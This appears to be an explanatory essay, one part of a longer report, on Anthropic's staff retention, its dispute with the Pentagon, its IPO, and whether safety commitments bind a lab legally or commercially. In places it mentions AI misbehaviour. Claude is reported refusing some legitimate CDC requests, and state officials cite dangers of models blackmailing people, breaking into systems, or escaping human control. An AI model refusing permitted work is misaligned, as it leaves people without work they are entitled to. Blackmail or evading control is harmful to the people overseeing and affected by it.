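Departures from DeepMind are clearer evidence that people leave when a lab stops being what they joined. Current and former staff told Nolan that some researchers felt Google's push to sell its Gemini models had displaced open-ended science. One former engineer said that anyone who joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab" and was suddenly asked to build products. But they missed scientific freedom, and they also mentioned cash offers from Meta and Microsoft and the appeal of shares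 in companies about to list. Of those who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If safety had been their main concern, far fewer would probably have chosen Meta, which got an F for existential safety in the AI Safety Index.

No published figures yet cover the period in which Anthropic faced its most serious charges. Anthropic's ratio of 22 is for 2025, before it dropped its general commitment to pause, and Zeki compiled its data in August 2026, before Coxon resigned. Newer averages could also miss the effect of the charges, because Zeki tracks 20,900 people at ten companies, and the totals would barely change if five of Anthropic's most important researchers left over a broken promise. A fall in the share of job offers that safety researchers accept would probably be an earlier sign.

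### Why most of them stay

The belief that brought mission-driven staff to Anthropic can also keep them there. Shaya Zarkesh, who led an internal research infrastructure team, quit around August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that "the world was better off because Anthropic existed". In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he explains that people who think Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good have a strong altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify if they help it stay at the frontier. He gradually became disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would risk falling behind.

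An employee who reasons this way can accept nearly everything a critic says and still stay. If Anthropic has weakened a promise, the employee may regret it, but will ask whether OpenAI or Meta would do better if it were ahead. Resigning would slow the lab they trust most. To persuade such a person to leave, critics have to show that Anthropic is no better than its rivals or that its presence makes the race worse, and both are much harder to prove than a broken promise.

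Zarkesh's experience also suggests that criticism reaches employees less well than their friendships with critics might imply. After leaving Anthropic, he had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, and was surprised by how much his view shifted. He thinks few people have had this experience because few leave. But he had doubts before he left, and people who seek out critics after resigning may be more inclined than most to agree with them.

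Even so, Zarkesh believes that Anthropic was founded on a sincere premise, selects altruistic employees and has a chief executive driven by "immense care for the world". Anthropic describes itself in similar terms. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) quotes the company's values statement, which describes the mission as "what we're all here for". Before the company's shares began trading, its president, Daniela Amodei, called it an unusual company with a "safety-first" culture. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remained true to its vision of AI that puts "safety and humans at the center". Former employees told Nolan that the company had struggled to maintain its safety culture, which implies that it had at least partly built one.

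Money is another reason to stay. Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for senior software engineers in August 2026, and equity could be worth far more. Fore cites reports that Dario Amodei worries about keeping employees who are committed to the mission, and that interviewers now ask candidates how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate said on an anonymous forum that he had admitted he would not be happy. The question shows that managers take the problem seriously, but the right answer is obvious, so it may mostly select people who can guess what the interviewer wants.

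Equity does not always keep people quiet. Employees lose unvested shares if they leave, but someone who has already sold several million dollars' worth can afford to resign. The stock market listing may therefore free Anthropic's long-serving researchers to leave while giving recent recruits more reason to stay. Money also cannot fully explain the company's high retention, since TechRepublic notes that Amodei refused to match Meta's enormous pay offers.

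When people leave on principle, the remaining staff may become easier to manage. Economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) argues that the people who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave, so it loses those who would have complained loudest. OpenAI lost much of its most safety-minded leadership when Anthropic's founders left, and again when Leike did. Critics who urge researchers to resign may gain brief publicity but lose an ally who could have objected internally. Hubinger and Marks put pressure on Anthropic while keeping their jobs, so they can still argue with their managers.

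### Growth and automation

Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and many of them do work that has little to do with AI safety. Fore found it advertising more than 500 jobs in August 2026, including about 90 in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) found that six leading labs, taken together, now have similar shares of sales, marketing and design staff to large technology companies, and even higher shares of recruiting, finance and legal staff.

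The number of researchers has grown just as fast. If a company's research staff grows by 152% in a year and few people leave, about 60% of them will have joined within the past 12 months. They arrived when Anthropic was already rich and famous, so they are probably more likely than recruits in 2021 to have come for money or status. Recent recruits can still care deeply about the mission, as Coxon did. Hiring salespeople doesn't reduce the number of researchers the company can't replace, but it does make safety a harder cause around which to organise a revolt like the one at OpenAI, where nine in ten employees signed the same letter. Managers who hear complaints from a few dozen researchers can more easily tell themselves that the rest of the company is content.

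AI may eventually weaken staff power more than growth does, because Anthropic plans to have AI do more of the work of building AI. As models become better able to do a researcher's job, the company loses less when that researcher resigns. In the formula above, C therefore falls, and N also falls because fewer people are hard to replace.

For a while, automation could instead increase researchers' leverage. SignalFire describes engineers at technology companies who can now use AI to do work that used to need five or six specialists. A lab that depends on a few such people would suffer badly if several left at once, and they could threaten to leave together more easily than a large department could. That leverage would last only until the models could do the work without them. Many researchers stay because they expect to have influence when the most dangerous decisions arrive, but if recursive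 self-improvement works as Anthropic hopes, those decisions may come when the company needs its researchers least.

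## Whether the charge costs a lab customers, investors or government favour

If AI takes over more of a lab's research, critics will gain less by winning over its researchers and will depend more on outsiders who can cost the lab money. Customers, officials and investors all had reason to judge Anthropic's safety brand in 2026. The US government judged it most harshly, punishing the company for keeping a promise.

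### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department of War did not at first see these limits as a security risk. While they were in place, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

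In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei argued by email that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and the company believed that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. According to WFMD, a Maryland radio station, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two sides disagreed over whether a supplier may set limits on the military beyond those in the law.

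Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to provide Claude without limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

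On the day of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Within about a week, the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had begun to stop using Claude. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

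Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the government had relied on two statutes. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures before her. But on April 8 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the other statute. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military gets AI during a war. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work.

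On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair process, and misapplied the statute. She wrote that officials had wanted "to make a public example" of Anthropic and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its own model. The evidence included an email that Under Secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei on March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company, saying the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Her order permanently barred the government from enforcing the measures, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

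Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) makes a serious argument for the government's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. The argument is that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Lin reasoned that the limits were only written terms, since Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, change a model once the military had it, or switch it off.

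On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not let the government blacklist a contractor for being "honest and upfront" about the limits it enforces. Lin's ruling against the government under a different statute stayed in force.

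On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

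### Attacks from opposite directions

In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "duplicity" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and said that behind its "sanctimonious rhetoric" it wanted a veto over military operations. This sounded like a charge of hypocrisy, but one of the four parts of that charge was missing, because Anthropic had not broken the standard it professed. Michael did allege a gain in his four-page memo, which was the government's whole written justification. He complained that Anthropic had used the negotiations for its "own public relations" and had grown hostile in the press.

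That complaint suggests that publicity did as much as the limits to provoke the government. The department had accepted the same two limits for well over a year. Lin found that by the time she ruled, the department's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind, and that their only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was that the department could not trust a company that criticised it. A quieter supplier with the same terms might have lost the Pentagon's business without losing the rest of the government's. Hegseth also told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. The invented lab Quarry, which has promised only to obey the law, would have signed at once.

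Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, the day of Hegseth's meeting with Amodei. Within a week, Anthropic was criticised for withdrawing one promise and the government punished it for keeping another. The timing was probably a coincidence, since Holden Karnofsky had been pushing for the new policy for a year. But a lab with a safety brand can expect both kinds of attack, because safety campaigners can treat any loosened limit as a betrayal, while officials who want fewer limits can see defiance in whatever limits remain.

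The same administration also attacked Anthropic for having too few safeguards. In June it put export controls on Fable 5, one of the company's most powerful models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO*, Anthropic had dismissed White House concerns that people could get around the model's guardrails. The two complaints are compatible, since an official could want firm guardrails for the public and none for the army. But this one was closer to a real charge of hypocrisy than Hegseth's was, because Anthropic advertises its caution and had reportedly dismissed a warning that its safeguards didn't work.

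A lab that loses favour with one audience can gain it with another. Semafor reported that most of Anthropic's fights with the White House had improved its reputation among the engineers it was trying to hire. That may help explain why the company gave up most of its restrictions in private but kept the last two, even under a threat to its whole government business. It told the department that dropping them "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". If it had given in, its own staff could have accused it of hypocrisy with unusually good reason. Amodei may have refused purely out of conviction, and outsiders cannot tell whether he did. If the fear of looking hypocritical did matter, it helped a lab keep a promise under heavy pressure, though it did not do so with the pledge to pause.

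In its October prospectus, Anthropic treated the political danger as ongoing. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its positions on regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic listed selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. The risk of backlash had already materialised, unlike many that companies list. Anthropic also said it expected to keep funding political groups and speaking out on AI policy, so it evidently thought the backlash worth enduring.

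### App users and business buyers

App users reacted to the dispute within a day. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on February 28 from the day before, while downloads of Claude rose 51%. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Within days, Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had rushed its deal and looked opportunistic, and the company added explicit wording against domestic surveillance of Americans. Pressure from users may have contributed, but OpenAI's employees and outside critics were also objecting.

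The shift was smaller than these percentages suggest, because very few people delete an app on a normal day. If one user in a thousand usually does, a 295% rise makes it about four in a thousand. Download figures also include anyone who tried Claude and went back to ChatGPT a week later. Some people switched because they disliked Trump or the military, and others may have first heard of Claude because the president attacked it.

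Users were also rewarding Anthropic for keeping a promise when doing so visibly hurt it, which is different from punishing a lab for breaking one. The closest thing to a test of whether users punish a broken promise came the same week, when Claude's downloads rose even though Anthropic had just withdrawn its general commitment to pause and the withdrawal had made headlines. A dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons is easy to follow, but few app users have probably read a scaling policy. This fits the boycott research, in which news coverage had more influence than shoppers did.

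Business customers had a more practical reason to leave. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor might do this whatever it thinks of Anthropic's sincerity, because removing Claude everywhere may be simpler than proving that nobody used it on a Pentagon job.

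Nolan reported that Anthropic warned in the prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases, buy nothing, or demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic had a legal reason to stress risks in the prospectus, and it gave the court its figures while arguing that it was suffering serious harm. Neither the warnings nor the figures are measured losses, and both concern the designation, so they give no estimate of how much a charge of hypocrisy would harm a lab.

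The government's purchases suggest that quality matters more to large buyers than reputation. On April 7 Anthropic announced a programme to use its Mythos model to defend computer systems. That month, according to news reports Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos, although NASA had ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's services weeks earlier. If an administration that had called Anthropic a danger to national security came back for a better model, a bank or software firm is unlikely to leave over a revised safety policy.

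Customers notice safety when it affects their work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this. A buyer like that wants a model that is safe in the sense of dependable, and may see extra caution as a defect. A lab could lose such customers by living up to its safety brand too strictly.

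### Letters from state officials

Public officials who oversee pension money challenged Anthropic before it sold any shares. In October, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, urged the company to postpone its listing until it had dealt with concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. In November, officials from Maryland, Illinois, Colorado, Connecticut and New Mexico wrote to Amodei and the board to ask how the company reconciled its warnings of catastrophe with its plan to go public.

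They made three demands, which Eastmoney's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026) summarised for Chinese investors the day before trading began:

- Anthropic should explain how it will manage the dangers it has warned of, including loss of human control and models that blackmail people or break into real systems.
- It should give shareholders real power to hold it to account, set an end date for the founders' special voting rights, and disclose more about how the Long-Term Benefit Trust works.
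- It should promise public reports on how delaying a model would affect its revenue, cash flow, debt payments and profits.

Amodei has promised to take as long as necessary to make models safe, but Anthropic's valuation assumes rapid growth. A lab's promise to delay would be more believable if the lab had worked out what a six-month delay would cost and shown that it could survive one. If a delay would leave it unable to pay for its computing, investors and safety campaigners would both want to know.

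Much of the letter would apply to a company with no safety brand. In June, 13 state financial officers wrote to SpaceX about its share structure, limited shareholder rights and board independence, according to the Maryland Comptroller's *Comptroller Lierman Joins Coalition of 13 State Financial Officers* (2026). In May, ten state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings carefully when it lists, because of Altman's reported personal stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI. New Mexico's treasurer, Laura Montoya, said every AI company should meet the November letter's demands. Anthropic's safety brand probably explains the first and third demands better than the second.

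The officials had little leverage over Anthropic. Its founders hold 50.1% of the vote, so pension funds cannot outvote them, and index funds cannot easily refuse to buy its shares. Bloomberg Tax's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reported the attorneys general's concern that state pensions would become "forced buyers" of OpenAI in the same way. In December, financial officials from five Democratic-run states instead asked Nasdaq and FTSE Russell to delay adding Anthropic to their indexes. But according to Reuters' *Five U.S. state leaders want to delay Anthropic’s index entry* (2026), they cited the risk of volatile trading, which is unrelated to whether the company keeps its word.

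### What the share price can show

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. It raised a record $81.3 billion in the offering and another $26 billion in a private placement, according to NPR. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the shares rose 17% on November 19, their first day of trading. They fell below $83 within a week, according to Terrats in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), but by December 4 they were about 45% above the offering price, at roughly $120, according to Fortune.

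Anthropic raised a great deal of money despite the MisAnthropic Statement, published the day before trading began, but this does not show that the statement had no effect. King's method of measuring a boycott's effect depends on a company's earlier share prices, and Anthropic had none. The 17% first-day rise is also unremarkable. Banks usually set the offer price a little low to make sure the shares sell, and Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, has found that American listings since 1980 have gained nearly a fifth on average on their first day.

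Random movement in the share price would hide even a large effect. Suppose the shares typically move by 5% a day, an invented figure but a modest one given their first two weeks. By the usual statistical standard, a one-day fall would have to be about 10%, or $150 billion of the $1.5 trillion valuation, before anyone could confidently distinguish it from chance. Criticism or any other news that day could therefore have caused a $100 billion fall that was too small to detect this way.

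Even a clear movement in the share price would be hard to interpret. Share prices depend on what investors expect to earn, so they could rise on evidence that a lab had become less careful. Signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI, and some investors may have considered that a reason to buy. Researchers would learn more by tracking how several labs' share prices moved after many kept and broken promises, but OpenAI, the most useful comparison, has delayed its listing.

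### When investors can sue over a safety claim

A stock market listing gives many more people a financial reason to check what a company says. American law lets investors sue over a false or misleading statement of fact, or a half-truth that leaves out what they needed to understand it. The statement must be material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Courts dismiss claims about vague boasts, known as puffery, because no reasonable investor relies on such boasts. Statements of opinion and intention can also mislead if the speaker does not believe them or conceals facts that undercut them.

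| Statement | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Amodei's remark on listing day that "an obsession with safety" is in Anthropic's DNA | Puffery, since nobody could prove it false |
| His promise to take "as long as is necessary" over safety | A statement of intention, misleading if he did not mean it or hid facts that made it implausible |
| The prospectus's admission that safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" | A warning that helps protect the company |
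| An invented claim that outside experts tested every model before release | A factual statement, and grounds for a suit if false and material |

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports the admission about safeguards, which is carefully worded. Courts have allowed suits against companies that described a danger as merely possible after it had already happened, and Anthropic avoided that mistake by writing "have been".

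Investors could sue mainly under two rules. Rule 10b-5 covers nearly any public statement, but investors must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly and that this caused their loss. Section 11 of the Securities Act covers the registration documents for an offering, and the company can be liable even for an honest error. But Section 11 damages are calculated from no more than the offer price. While Anthropic's shares trade at around $120, someone who still holds shares bought at $83 has no loss to recover.

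Older cases suggest that a lab has little to fear from calling itself responsible, but could be in serious trouble if it vouches for a particular model while withholding bad test results. Shareholders sued Goldman Sachs over general assurances, such as that its clients' interests came first, and lost their class action in 2023 after more than a decade, largely because the statements were so generic. After a fatal 737 MAX crash, Boeing assured the public that the plane was safe while it knew of a specific problem with the flight controls. In 2022, it paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors.

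No investor appears to have won damages in court from a leading AI developer over a safety claim. The SEC has punished smaller firms for "AI washing", as in 2024, when two investment advisers paid a combined $400,000 over false claims about using AI, but those claims concerned what their technology could do rather than its safety. The state of California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face hacking incident. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry. The commission can act against companies that deceive customers, but an inquiry alone is not evidence that it doubts Anthropic's safety claims.

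Securities law is a poor way to enforce a promise to be careful, because it compensates investors for money they lost by being misled. If a lab skips a promised safety test, releases the model early and profits, its shareholders have no loss to sue over until something goes wrong or the truth comes out. Keeping a promise to pause, however, could lower the share price at once. The threat of a suit therefore gives a lab good reason to word its promises cautiously, but much less reason to keep them when doing so is expensive.

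Critics could also try to use Anthropic's legal form against it in court. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue to make directors balance profit against the public benefit if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A campaign group could raise $2 million but would probably lose the case, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgement would approve it.
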